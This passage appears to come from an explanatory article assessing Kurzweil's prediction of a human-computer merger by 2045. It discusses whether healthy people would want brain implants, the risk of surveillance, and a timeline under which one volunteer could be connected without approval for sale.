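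Healthy people also have to want the device. Kean doubts that they would, and jokes about Kurzweil calling a plan to put billions of robots in the blood "noninvasive". The Cato review warns that governments could use AI to watch and censor their citizens, which would be a much greater danger if people's brains were online. Kurzweil asks in the book whether psychological and cultural forces will make people more cautious about merging.

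On the other hand, millions of healthy people have had laser eye surgery just to avoid wearing glasses. A device that made its users far more intelligent would be much more tempting, and people whose colleagues had one might feel they needed it to keep their jobs. Today's implants have no comparable benefit for healthy people.

Merging one volunteer with a computer would be much easier than merging a whole society. Experimental implants don't need approval for sale, so a research team could in principle connect one person as soon as the animal studies were finished. If those studies took four years, the team could begin them with a working device as late as 2041 and still meet the 2045 date. That would not fulfill Kurzweil's forecast, which is about people in general, but it is the version of a merger by 2045 that depends least on regulators and public demand.
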